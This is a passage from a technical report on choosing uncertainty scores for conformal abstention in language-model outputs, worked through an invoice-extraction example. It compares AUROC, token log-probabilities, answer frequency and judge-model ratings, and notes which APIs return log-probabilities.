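Repairing the probabilities therefore won't reduce abstention unless the repair changes the order of the answers. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), recalibrating with an increasing function doesn't change the ranking part of the gap between a real classifier and one that orders its answers perfectly. Temperature scaling, a popular repair that divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, is a partial exception. It can reorder cases slightly,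 and other researchers have measured small gains from it. The paper considers histogram binning poorly suited to reducing the gap. Binning gives every case in a bin the same value, so it also loses any order within the bin.

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried such repairs on seven existing scores, training a separate model to turn each score into a better-calibrated confidence and then measuring the AUROC again. Often it stayed the same or fell, which they attributed to overfitting. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC of one score based on the model's token probabilities fell from 0.60 to 0.50. In one exception, on the same questions with another language model, the AUROC of a score based on sampled answers rose from 0.48 to 0.72. No increasing function of the score could produce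 that rise, so the trained model must have reordered the answers. Apparently both high and low values of that score could signal an error.

### Equal AUROCs, different workloads

Two scores with the same AUROC can lead to quite different workloads, because AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve while the company uses only one point on it.

A hypothetical "error detector" scores 60% of wrong records above every correct record and mixes the other 40% randomly among the correct ones. An "all-clear detector" scores 60% of correct records below every wrong record and mixes the other 40% randomly among the wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

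At a 5% joint error rate, the company abstains on 45% of invoices with the error detector and 39% with the all-clear detector. If it can accept 8%, it abstains on 12% with the error detector and 31% with the all-clear detector. The 12% consists of the 120 wrong records that the error detector flags in every 1,000 invoices.

The difference is larger with a 5% limit on the error rate among answers. The all-clear detector meets this limit by abstaining on about 45% of invoices. The error detector can't meet it. After it removes the 120 errors it can detect, 80 wrong records and 800 correct ones remain. Its scores don't separate them, so about 9% of released records are wrong at every stricter threshold.

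An engineer choosing between scores should compare their abstention rates at the company's target, on labeled cases that are not used to set the final threshold.

### Ties

Many scores for language-model outputs take only a few values, such as a judge's grades from 1 to 10, and the system has to release or withhold all records with the same score together.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 records get the judge's best grade and 60 of these are wrong. Releasing the 600 would give a joint error rate of 6%, which is over the limit. Because they all share the best grade, no threshold can release only some of them, so the system withholds all 1,000 records.

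If random noise breaks the ties, the system can release about 500 of the 600 records, chosen at random, with about 50 errors among them. Abstention falls from 100% to about 50%, but the system can release one record and withhold another with identical evidence. A finer score would be better, provided the extra detail is related to correctness.

### Small calibration sets and cautious bounds

The calibration set also affects how often the system abstains. Under the normal assumption, with an AUROC of 0.80 and the 5% limit on joint error, a very large set gives an abstention rate of 39%. With 99 labeled records, the average is only a little higher, about 41%, but the rate for any one set depends heavily on which records it contains. About 80% of such sets would give a rate between 26% and 56%.

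A high-probability guarantee requires more abstention. With 999 calibration records, a 10% chance of failure and the same score, the system abstains about 44% of the time under the exact binomial bound and 64% under Hoeffding's inequality. Choosing the cruder Hoeffding bound increases this company's abstention rate about as much as replacing its score with one that has an AUROC of 0.65.

Kotte found a similar effect across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Hoeffding's inequality certified a threshold in 51 of them, a bound that uses the observed variance of the losses did so in 72, and a third bound, based on a betting scheme, did so in 80. Most combinations failed with every bound, which Kotte attributes largely to base error rates far above the target.

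### Log-probability against agreement: the 2024 test

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran an early direct test of how the choice of score affects abstention. They compared three scores while keeping the model, the questions and the conformal procedures fixed. The model, Google's Gemini Pro, answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 Temporal Sequences questions, which ask when a person could have visited a place, given a list of sightings.

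For each question they took the model's answer at temperature zero, a setting that picks the most probable token at every step, and sampled 10 more answers with some randomness. The scores were:

- log-probability: the log-probability of the whole temperature-zero answer;
- match count: how many of the 10 extra answers resemble it, with Gemini itself rating the similarity of each pair;
- expected match count: the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability Gemini gives each one when asked how many of the extra answers mean the same.

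The last score needs one prompt instead of ten and is continuous, but it requires access to token probabilities. The paper also reports that dividing the log-probability by the answer's length never did better.

They kept a fifth of the questions for testing and drew calibration sets of various sizes from the rest, ten times for each size. The table gives the average abstention rates for conformal risk control with the largest calibration sets (3,200 and 800 questions). The figures in parentheses are the error rates among answers, which are the paper's average joint error rate divided by its average share of questions answered.

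| Dataset and joint error target | Log-probability | Match count | Expected match count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 61.4% (10%) | 40.5% (3%) | 33.1% (5%) |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 21.9% (11%) | 11.2% (7%) | 11.7% (9%) |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 54.4% (14%) | 100% (no answers) | 65.3% (20%) |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 37.1% (23%) | 14.0% (16%) | 11.5% (16%) |

On Temporal Sequences, which has longer answers, log-probability did much worse than the other two scores. The paper doesn't give base error rates, but runs with almost no abstention suggest about 12% on Temporal Sequences and 20% on TriviaQA. With a 12% base error rate and a 5% target, a system using a score unrelated to correctness would abstain on about 60% of questions. With log-probability, the system abstained on 61%, and the answers it gave were hardly more accurate than the full set of answers.

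Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call the scores comparable on TriviaQA, which is fair on average, but log-probability abstained least at the 10% target and about three times as often as the others at 20%. The test set had only 200 questions, so small differences mean little. Agreement between answers also seems to stop separating right answers from wrong ones at the stricter 10% target. With the expected match count as its score, the system released about 70 answers, and roughly a fifth of them were wrong, the same proportion as for all questions.

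The 100% abstention rate for match count seems to result from ties, though the paper doesn't discuss the cause. In several settings with smaller calibration sets, the averages are consistent with nine runs that withheld every answer and one that answered about 81% of the questions, with a joint error rate of about 12%. Those would be the questions for which all 10 extra answers matched. If so, even the strictest threshold that released any answers had an error rate above the 10% limit.

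Ties also affected the match count on Temporal Sequences. On the test questions, requiring 10 matches led to 40.5% abstention and 1.5% joint error, and requiring 9 led to 20.9% and 4.2%, with no threshold in between. With 900 calibration questions and the 5% target, the average abstention rate was 30.7%, halfway between these two rates, so about half the runs must have used each threshold. The expected match count doesn't have these steps, so its joint error could get closer to the 5% target.

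Calibration size mattered most for the weakest score. With 20 calibration questions and the 5% target on Temporal Sequences, the system abstained on 89% of questions using log-probability and 36% using the expected match count. With 10 or 15 calibration questions, it abstained on every question regardless of the score, as the rule requires at that target. An uncorrected method, which picks the threshold where the calibration error is at most 5%, did answer some questions with a calibration set of 10, but its joint error rate averaged 7.7% with log-probability and 7.9% with the expected match count.

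The choice of bound could matter more than the choice of score here too. The variance-based bound that helped in Kotte's experiments was the most conservative in this test, because the other bounds were designed for losses that are only 0 or 1. With this bound and 300 calibration questions, the system withheld every answer under all three scores, on both datasets and at both targets.

### Later comparisons

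Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on six question sets with three small open models, using 1,000 random splits of the calibration and test data. Their procedure works the other way around. It fixes the share of questions the model answers and then bounds the share of answers that are correct. That share is (1−π)G divided by the share answered, so with the answer rate fixed, the score again matters only through G. (The bound uses the proportion of correct answers in the calibration set as if it were the true one, which makes it approximate.)

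A score that Xu and colleagues built from the model's internal activations did best at answer rates from 10% to 90%, with 75.0% of answers correct on average, though it had the advantage of training on labeled answers. None of the other eight scores was best everywhere, and a score's performance on one model is weak evidence of its performance on another. On a set of math problems, perplexity, which is based on the average token log-probability, had an AUROC of 0.53 with Google's Gemma-3-4B and 0.77 with Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B. On TruthfulQA, P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, had an AUROC of 0.70 with Gemma and 0.40 with LLaMA. An AUROC of 0.40 is worse than chance, so answering only when that score is high would favor wrong answers.

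Agreement doesn't always outperform probability as it did in the 2024 test, either. *IntroConformal* (2026) applied conformal risk control to models that answer questions about images, using one score based on probabilities and another based on meaning. Both kept the error below the guaranteed level. The meaning-based score had low error but abstained often, while the probability score abstained much less.

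AUROC figures also depend on how outputs are labelled right or wrong. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. For each question they sampled 50 queries, ran them and grouped those that returned the same result. The score was the share of queries in the largest group. They computed it once with the benchmark's single database and once with a stricter suite of several databases, and also used each to label answers as right or wrong. In all 16 comparisons, scores of this kind looked better when the same databases had produced both the groups and the labels.

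Measured with the suite's labels, grouping with the suite improved the AUROC by about nine points on two models. Two human experts then labeled the answers without seeing either set of labels. Measured with the experts' labels, the improvement was 7.0 points on one model and 1.5 on the other. In the invoice example, raising the AUROC ten points, from 0.80 to 0.90, lowers abstention by 14 percentage points, so an error of this size in the AUROC could lead a company to pick the wrong score.

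The concern Liu and colleagues raise also applies to the 2024 test, which used Gemini's similarity ratings on Temporal Sequences both to count matches and to judge which answers were correct. A hand check of 100 of these judgments found 4 mistakes. This limits the possible bias, but only about 12% of answers were wrong, so that error rate isn't negligible. On TriviaQA, where the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, the agreement scores had no consistent advantage.

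## What can token log-probabilities tell about an output?

In the 2024 test on Temporal Sequences, summing an answer's token log-probabilities did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The sum is one of several scores an engineer can compute from token probabilities, and these scores differ mainly in how they treat length.

### The formulas

Suppose an output has L tokens, and let p_i be the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the input and all earlier tokens. The summed negative log-probability is

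S = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_L),

with natural logarithms. This is the negative logarithm of the whole output's probability, and every token adds to it unless its probability was exactly 1.

Dividing the total negative log-probability, S, by the number of tokens, L, gives the mean, S/L. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, exp(−S/L), as a confidence score. Perplexity, also common, is exp(S/L). Both scores are monotonic in S/L, so a conformal threshold on any of the three withholds the same outputs. Another score, −log(min p_i), uses only the least likely token.

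Token entropy and the margin also take into account the tokens that the model could have produced instead. The entropy at position i is

H_i = −Σ_v p_i(v) log p_i(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, and log 2, or about 0.69, if two tokens share it equally. The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up. A small margin is suspicious, so the nonconformity score is 1 minus the margin. Both measures give one value per token, and the engineer has to take the average or the worst value over the output.

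Entropy and margin can rank outputs differently. Suppose the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.55. If the digit 8 has the other 0.45, the margin is 0.10 and the entropy is 0.69. If the nine other digits have 0.05 each, the margin is 0.50 and the entropy is 1.68. The first case is more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy, while the log-probability of the 3 is the same in both.

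Margin and entropy don't depend on which token the software selected. If 3 has a probability of 0.95 and 8 has a probability of 0.05, the margin is 0.90 and the entropy is 0.20, which both look safe even when random sampling selects the 8. The negative log-probability of the 8 is 3.0, which is high because the token was unlikely. This problem doesn't arise at temperature zero, where the software always selects the most probable token.

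Calculating the exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to *openai responses options*, a source file from a third-party software library. These are usually enough for a close estimate. If the 20 tokens cover 99% of the probability and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the way the remaining 1% is distributed can change the entropy by at most about 0.12 nats.

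### How length distorts the scores

The table gives scores for three outputs, with higher values more suspicious. The first is wrong and has 10 tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, a misread digit, with 0.55. The second is correct and has 40 tokens, all with a probability of 0.98. The third contains the same misread digit and 199 other tokens that each have a probability of 0.99.

| Score | Wrong, 10 tokens | Correct, 40 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens |
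|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.69 | 0.81 | 2.60 |
| Mean | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Sum with length penalty | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Least likely token | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The sum ranks the correct output as more suspicious than the short wrong one, because 40 slightly uncertain tokens add up to more than one very uncertain digit. It ranks the long wrong output highest, but mostly because of its length. A correct output of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.98, would have a sum of 4.04.

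The mean token log-probability ranks the short wrong output correctly but misranks the long one. The long output has 199 nearly certain tokens, so the wrong digit barely changes the average, and the output scores as safer than the correct one.

Google researchers devised the length penalty in the table for machine translation in 2016, as a compromise. It divides the sum by ((5+L)/6)^0.6, which grows more slowly than L. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch et al., 2023) normalizes for length this way, as does *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo et al., 2024) when it computes probabilities for comparison with its own method. No fixed penalty works for every mixture of lengths. This one ranks all three outputs correctly, but it would give a correct output of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.98, a score of 0.49, above the short wrong output's 0.40.

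Scoring an output by its least likely token avoids dilution, but the score still depends on length. Suppose each token of a correct output has a 1% chance of having a probability below 0.55 for some harmless reason, independently of the others. About 10% of correct 10-token outputs will contain such a token, compared with about 87% of correct 200-token outputs. If the system used 0.55 as the threshold for all lengths, it would withhold most of the correct 200-token outputs.

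Bouchard and Chauhan compared the geometric mean of the token probabilities with the lowest token probability on answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, using 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers accepted. The lowest probability had the higher F1 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks and the two with short factual answers, while the geometric mean did better on the two sets of arithmetic problems. Longer worked solutions may contain unlikely tokens that reflect only a choice of wording, which would explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

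The size of the benefit varied too. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 28% of the model's answers were correct. Accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.44, and scoring answers by their least likely token raised this to 0.56. On the arithmetic set SVAMP, 70% of the answers were correct. Accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82, and scoring by the geometric mean raised this only to 0.86. None of the benchmarks involved extracting information from documents, as the invoice system does.

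### Scoring only the tokens that carry the answer

Much of a JSON record consists of braces, quotation marks and field names that are the same in every record, and the model gives them probabilities close to 1. They add almost nothing to the sum, but they pull the mean toward 0. The engineer can avoid this by computing the same measures over the tokens of one field. If that field is the total and occupies four tokens of the long record, three at probability 0.99 and the misread digit at 0.55, the mean over the field is 0.157, twelve times the mean over the record.

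Each field then has its own score. Since the invoice company counts a record as wrong if any field is wrong, it could use the highest field score as the record's score. Vendor names may have higher scores than dates even when both are correct, because names have more spellings, and the vendor field would then determine most decisions. To correct for this, the company could replace each field's score with its rank among that field's scores on a separate set of records before taking the highest.

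A field's token probabilities also depend on everything the model wrote before it. Quach and colleagues scored individual sentences in longer texts by their token probabilities and noted that a correct sentence may get a low probability because it follows an incorrect one. Similarly, a misread vendor on an invoice could lower the probability of a correct date. Quach and colleagues also tried a classifier that judged each sentence independently, which let the system keep more sentences under the same guarantee.

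Some fields allow only a fixed list of values. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026), for example, language models label network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. The software appends each possible label to the description of the traffic and reads the probabilities of the label's tokens, a technique called teacher forcing, rather than letting the model generate a label freely. Because a tokenizer can merge characters across the boundary between description and label, the software locates the start of the label by finding the longest prefix that the token sequences share.

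Li then adds up the negative log-probabilities of each label's tokens, which gives a total L(x, y) for label y, and normalizes over the fixed list of labels:

p(y | x) = exp(−L(x, y)) / Σ_k exp(−L(x, k)).

The nonconformity score is 1 − p(y | x). Normalizing makes the label probabilities sum to 1 but, as Li notes, doesn't remove the effect of length. Suppose an invoice field for expense type allows either "travel", a single token with a probability of 0.6, or a four-token label whose first token has a probability of 0.4 and whose other tokens have 0.9 each. The longer label's total probability is 0.4 × 0.9³, or about 0.29, so normalizing raises "travel" from 60% to 67%. The three extra tokens lower the longer label's probability, perhaps because the model also gave some probability to other ways of finishing it.

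Averaging over the tokens would cause a worse error here. The mean negative log-probability is 0.51 for "travel" and 0.31 for the longer label, so the less probable label would get the better score. The longer label's last three tokens are easy to predict given the first, so they lower its average.

Li solves this by keeping the list and wording of the labels the same in calibration and in use. The coverage guarantee then holds whatever the label lengths, but the size of the prediction sets and the results for particular labels can still depend on how the tokenizer splits them. Renaming a category after calibration would change the scoring rule, so the company would have to calibrate again.

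### What the signal captures

Token probabilities are most useful when the model is uncertain about a single decisive token. If a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, the model may split its probability between the two digits, which raises the record's nonconformity score. The model already computes these probabilities to produce the output, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that a score of this kind needs only simple arithmetic on one response, so it adds no delay and requires no extra generation.

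Token log-probabilities don't reveal an error that the model makes with high probability. An extractor that has learned to take the net amount as the total will assign the wrong digits as high a probability as it assigns correct digits elsewhere. Suppose 60 of the invoice company's 200 wrong records are of this kind, and the score places the other 140 above every correct record. The company can release at most 50 errors per 1,000 invoices. It has to withhold the 140 and then a sixth of the remaining 860 to remove 10 more errors, so the system abstains on 28% of invoices, compared with 15% for a perfect score.

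A correct output can also have a low probability when several outputs mean the same thing. A model may put all its probability on the correct invoice date but split it among three formats, with 0.40 for "2026-03-03", 0.35 for "3 March 2026" and 0.25 for "March 3, 2026". The first version then scores −log 0.40, or 0.92, which is higher than the 0.60 of the misread digit in the earlier example. The relevant probability is that of the meaning, which is the sum over all the ways of writing it, or 1 in this case. An instruction that fixes the date format removes most of this problem. In free text, the model can always begin a sentence differently or choose a synonym, and each such choice lowers the output's probability without changing the facts it states.

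This fits the 2024 test, in which log-probability did worst on the dataset with longer answers. Dividing by length didn't help there. That is expected if the problem was uncertainty about wording, because the mean still includes every word. P(True) asks the model for the probability that its finished answer is true, so it scores a single token instead of the whole text.

### Post-training and hidden reasoning

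Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, and it is lowest when the probability of each token matches how often that token occurs in that context. This gives some reason to expect a well-trained model's probabilities to be calibrated, at least for text like its training data.

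Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, has a different goal. One common form rewards good outputs and penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior. The ideal result of this training is

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where p is the original probability of output y, r is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives the gross amount on an invoice 60% and the net amount 40%. If the reward for the gross amount is higher by 2β, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability becomes 92%. The new figure reflects the reward as well as how often such an amount is right.

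Quach and colleagues cite four papers from 2020 to 2023 in which models were overconfident even when wrong. They also cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023) for the finding that post-training made this overconfidence worse. But overconfidence alone doesn't harm a conformal method, which uses only the order of the scores. If the reward raised the odds of the gross amount by the same factor on every invoice, invoices with that answer would stay in the same order, and calibration would produce a different threshold. Abstention increases when the reward changes the odds by different amounts on different invoices for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as a preference for a certain style.

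More recent evidence on the order of scores is mixed. Bouchard and Chauhan found in 2025 that token probabilities from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a post-trained model, still helped to pick out correct answers. On SVAMP, keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.6 raised accuracy from 70% to 85%. In the 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues, perplexity on math problems was nearly useless with one small model and fairly good with another. These experiments do not isolate the effect of post-training, which would require testing one model on the same questions before and after it.

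Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and providers often hide it from the user. The probabilities of the answer's tokens are then conditional on that reasoning. Writing h for the hidden reasoning, the model's overall probability for an answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ_h p(h | x) · p(y | x, h),

but the answer's tokens reveal only p(y | x, h) for the one chain h that the model happened to write. Suppose the extractor decides in its reasoning whether the invoice's total is the gross or the net amount, and chooses gross in 70% of runs and net in 30%. By the time it writes the JSON record, the decision is already in the text. It copies the digits with a probability of perhaps 0.999, whichever amount it chose. The score is close to 0 in every run, although three runs in ten give a different answer.

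How much of the uncertainty appears in the reasoning instead of the answer depends on the task. The model may choose between two amounts while reasoning but still split its probability between possible readings of a smudged digit when it writes the record. A company that runs an open model can measure this by comparing the answer's token probabilities with how often the answer recurs over repeated runs. It could also score the reasoning tokens, but the problems of length and wording are worse there because a chain of reasoning can be thousands of tokens long.

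### Conformal language modeling

Quach and colleagues used token probabilities to decide when to stop sampling. Their system returns a set of candidate outputs, and the guarantee is that the set contains at least one acceptable output. It works as follows:

1. Sample an output from the model.
2. Discard it if its length-normalized probability is below a threshold λ₂, or if its overlap with an output already in the set is above a threshold λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
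3. Compute a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if it is at least λ₃ or if the system has drawn 20 samples, and go back to step 1 otherwise.

The three thresholds have to be calibrated together, and the loss (whether the set lacks an acceptable output) need not change monotonically with them. Quach and colleagues therefore used Learn then Test. They used part of the calibration data to find and order promising combinations of thresholds, then tested these in that order on the rest. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the sets produced by the chosen combination contain an acceptable output for at least a fraction 1−ε of new inputs.

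The paper compares several confidence scores for the set. The simplest is the number of samples. If each sample were acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others, a set would need log ε / log(1−p) samples, rounded up, to have at least a 1−ε chance of containing an acceptable one. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, that is two samples. This is too simple for the invoice extractor, whose 80% is an average over invoices. If it misreads the same 20% every time, more samples won't help. The other scores use the probabilities of the outputs in the set, taking either the highest (MAX) or the sum (SUM).

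The tests covered trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, with δ = 0.05. All the scores met the guarantee, as the theory predicts. On the trivia questions, MAX and SUM produced sets less than half as large as counting, averaged over the range of error levels. On the two tasks with longer texts, counting gave sets of competitive size, although MAX still needed fewer unnecessary samples. Length and wording may again be the reason. The trivia answers came from Meta's LLaMA-13B without any further training, so the trivia result is not evidence about the probabilities of post-trained models.

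The limit of 20 samples also restricts which error rates the method can guarantee. If the model produces no acceptable output in 20 attempts for 12% of inputs, no choice of thresholds can bring the error below 12%. For a target below that, the calibration normally returns no valid combination of thresholds.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes several methods from 2025 and 2026 that calibrate when a reasoning model should stop thinking or when to reject an agent's sequence of actions. Its own method starts from the language model's probabilities and calibrates a family of modified output distributions from which the system samples.

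### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can compute all the scores above. Users of commercial models depend on what the provider returns, and OpenAI has restricted access to log-probabilities for its newer models. According to the November 13, 2026 version of OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship since September 3, does not support them. The entries for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed on September 22, don't state whether those models do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, stated that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

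Users on OpenAI's developer forum have reported which models return log-probabilities, though their reports are less reliable than documentation and can quickly go out of date. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, active in March 2026, a user quotes an error message that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while others report that GPT-5.1 still returned some. The thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a request that successfully returned them from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model without hidden reasoning.

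In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a user who had switched reasoning off reported receiving log-probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list when the request enforced a JSON schema. If the invoice system had the same limitation, the company would have to choose between a guaranteed format and a token-based score. Even when an interface provides both, enforcing a schema can distort the probabilities.

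Whether Google's Gemini returns token log-probabilities depends on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error, and a reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet return log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply dates from December 2025 or earlier and doesn't establish what Gemini's own interface offers. Bouchard and Chauhan did obtain token probabilities from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

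A company without access to its model's log-probabilities could use teacher forcing to run the invoice and the finished record through an open model and get probabilities for the record's tokens. The guarantee would hold as for any other score, but the score would measure how improbable the record is under the open model, which may be worse at reading invoices than the model that wrote the record.

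### Answer frequency as a substitute

The other way to manage without log-probabilities is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. Su and colleagues calculate that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96 / (2 × 0.01))² = 9,604 samples. But a conformal method needs only the order of the scores, so they use a few dozen samples at most. On 2,000 trivia questions, with 20 samples each from Meta's Llama-2-7B, answers that came up more often had higher average probabilities.

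The main drawback is ties. With 10 samples, the frequency of an answer can only be a multiple of 0.1, and many answers to different questions share the same value. Su and colleagues break the ties with two further terms. Their nonconformity score for an answer a to a question x is

N = −F(a) + λ₁·H(x) − λ₂·C(a),

where F is the answer's frequency among the m samples and H is the entropy of all the frequencies for that question, divided by log m. C is the cosine similarity in meaning between the answer and the most frequent one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the influence of the two extra terms.

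Suppose the extractor reads an invoice ten times. Six readings of the total are 1,280 and four are 1,180. The frequency of 1,280 is 0.6 and H is 0.29. On a second invoice, six readings are again 1,280, but the other four all differ from one another. The frequency is still 0.6, but H is 0.53, so the second invoice scores as more suspicious. The similarity term applies only to answers other than the most frequent one. A company that always releases or withholds the most frequent record can therefore drop the term. Dropping it also avoids a possible error, since a model that compares texts may rate totals that differ by one digit as very similar.

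Su and colleagues built prediction sets with this score and compared them with sets based on log-probabilities. The table shows the average number of answers per set for Llama-2-13B. Smaller sets are better, and a set can be empty.

| Dataset and error level | Standard conformal prediction with probabilities | Conformal language modeling | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.19 |
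| TriviaQA, 30% | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| WebQuestions, 35% | 4.61 | 4.54 | 5.33 |
| WebQuestions, 40% | 3.01 | 2.86 | 2.68 |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

The frequency score did slightly better in most settings, but clearly worse at the strictest level on WebQuestions, a harder set of questions typed into a search engine. In a separate test on TriviaQA, with 20 samples per question and a 20% error level, adding the extra terms to frequency reduced the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27. All the models were open models from 2023, and the error levels were far above the 5% that the invoice company can accept.

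The procedure has a small flaw. Su and colleagues chose the weights on separate validation data, but they judged each pair of weights by thresholds already computed from the calibration set. The calibration cases therefore indirectly influenced the scoring rule, which the proof doesn't allow. The effect seems negligible, since the sets contained the true answer in 80.1% of TriviaQA cases at the 20% error level. Choosing the weights before using the calibration set would avoid the problem.

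High error levels are partly unavoidable with this method, because the samples sometimes contain no acceptable answer. Su and colleagues set a calibration question's score to infinity if the true answer isn't among its samples. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the lowest error level that sampling allows, which is N/(N+1) times the share of the N calibration questions whose samples contain no acceptable answer. If 120 of 999 questions have no acceptable answer among their samples, the limit is 12%. Some earlier methods removed such questions from the calibration set, which made the model look more capable than it was, but *SConU* keeps them. The limit applies to prediction sets, not to abstention.

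When log-probabilities are available, an engineer can combine them with how often each answer appears among the samples. For multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues describe the score 1 − w₁·P − w₂·F, where P is the model's probability for an option, F is the option's frequency among the samples, and the weights sum to 1. The probability also breaks ties between options with the same frequency.

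For models with hidden reasoning, the frequency of an answer across repeated runs can show uncertainty that the token log-probabilities miss. Each run produces a new chain of reasoning, so an extractor that chooses the gross amount in 70% of runs and the net amount in 30% will show roughly that split in its answers, even though the digits themselves always have a probability near 1. This takes a lot of compute, since 20 samples require 20 full runs with all their reasoning.

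Sampling temperature also affects the size of the prediction sets. On TriviaQA, Su and colleagues got their smallest sets at a temperature of 0.75 and larger ones at 0.5 and at higher temperatures. Users of GPT-6 Astra can't adjust the temperature, because OpenAI doesn't support custom values for that model either, but they can still count how often each answer appears at the default setting. At any temperature, counting misses errors that recur in every run.

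## What can a judge model's rating tell about an output?

Counting repeated answers misses any error that the extractor makes in every run. A judge model can catch some of these errors because it compares the finished record with the invoice and rates how well they match. The company can then turn the judge's reply into a nonconformity score in several ways.

### Turning a reply into a score

The simplest reply is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the record is correct. A yes scores 0 and a no scores 1, so there is only one useful threshold. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of wrong records and 10% of correct ones. If the system releases everything the judge accepts, it releases wrong records for 4% of invoices, which is within the company's 5% limit. It abstains on 24%. If the judge rejects only 70% of wrong records, the joint error rate is 6%, which exceeds the limit, so the system has to withhold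 everything.

A Likert rating, a grade on a short scale such as 1 to 5, allows a few more thresholds. The nonconformity score is 5 minus the grade, and many records still tie.

The judge could also state a percentage, such as "90% likely to be correct". This scale is finer, but the number may be a poor guide to correctness. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested several measures of a judge's confidence in its own verdict about which of two texts people would prefer. When GPT-4 Turbo stated its confidence as a number, the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.55 on each of two datasets, barely above chance. The probability the model assigned to its chosen verdict did better, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.73.

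Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models judge their own answers and measured a similar probability. The prompt shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True", and the nonconformity score is 1 minus P(True). The tests included trivia, code and arithmetic. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Poor calibration alone wouldn't harm a conformal threshold, but P(True) can also rank answers in the wrong order. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it did worse than chance with one small model on TruthfulQA.

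Kadavath and colleagues also tried a prompt that first shows the model five of its own answers to the same question. If other runs read an invoice total as 1,180, showing those answers could reveal that a reading of 1,280 is doubtful. The rating then also reflects how well the samples agree, but it requires five extra runs.

If the judge's interface returns log-probabilities, the company can see how likely every grade was, including those the judge didn't give. G-Eval, a judging method from 2023, uses these probabilities to compute a weighted mean:

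r̄ = Σ_r r · p(r) / Σ_r p(r),

where r runs over the grades from 1 to 5 and p(r) is the probability of that grade's token. The nonconformity score is 5 − r̄.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities, but the company can average grades from several judges, prompt wordings or runs. Three whole-number grades from 1 to 5 have 13 possible averages, so ties are less common than with a single grade.

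### Two outputs with the same grade

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the token log-probabilities behind several ratings of summaries. The table converts these to probabilities for two summaries that were both rated 4.

| Grade | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 12% | less than 0.1% |
| 3 | 35% | 3% |
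| 4 | 52% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 40% |
| Weighted mean | 3.40 | 4.37 |

If the company's judge produced these figures for two invoice records, both would score 1 on the printed grade, so no threshold could separate them. With the weighted mean, record A would score 1.60 and record B 0.63, so a threshold of 1 would withhold A and release B.

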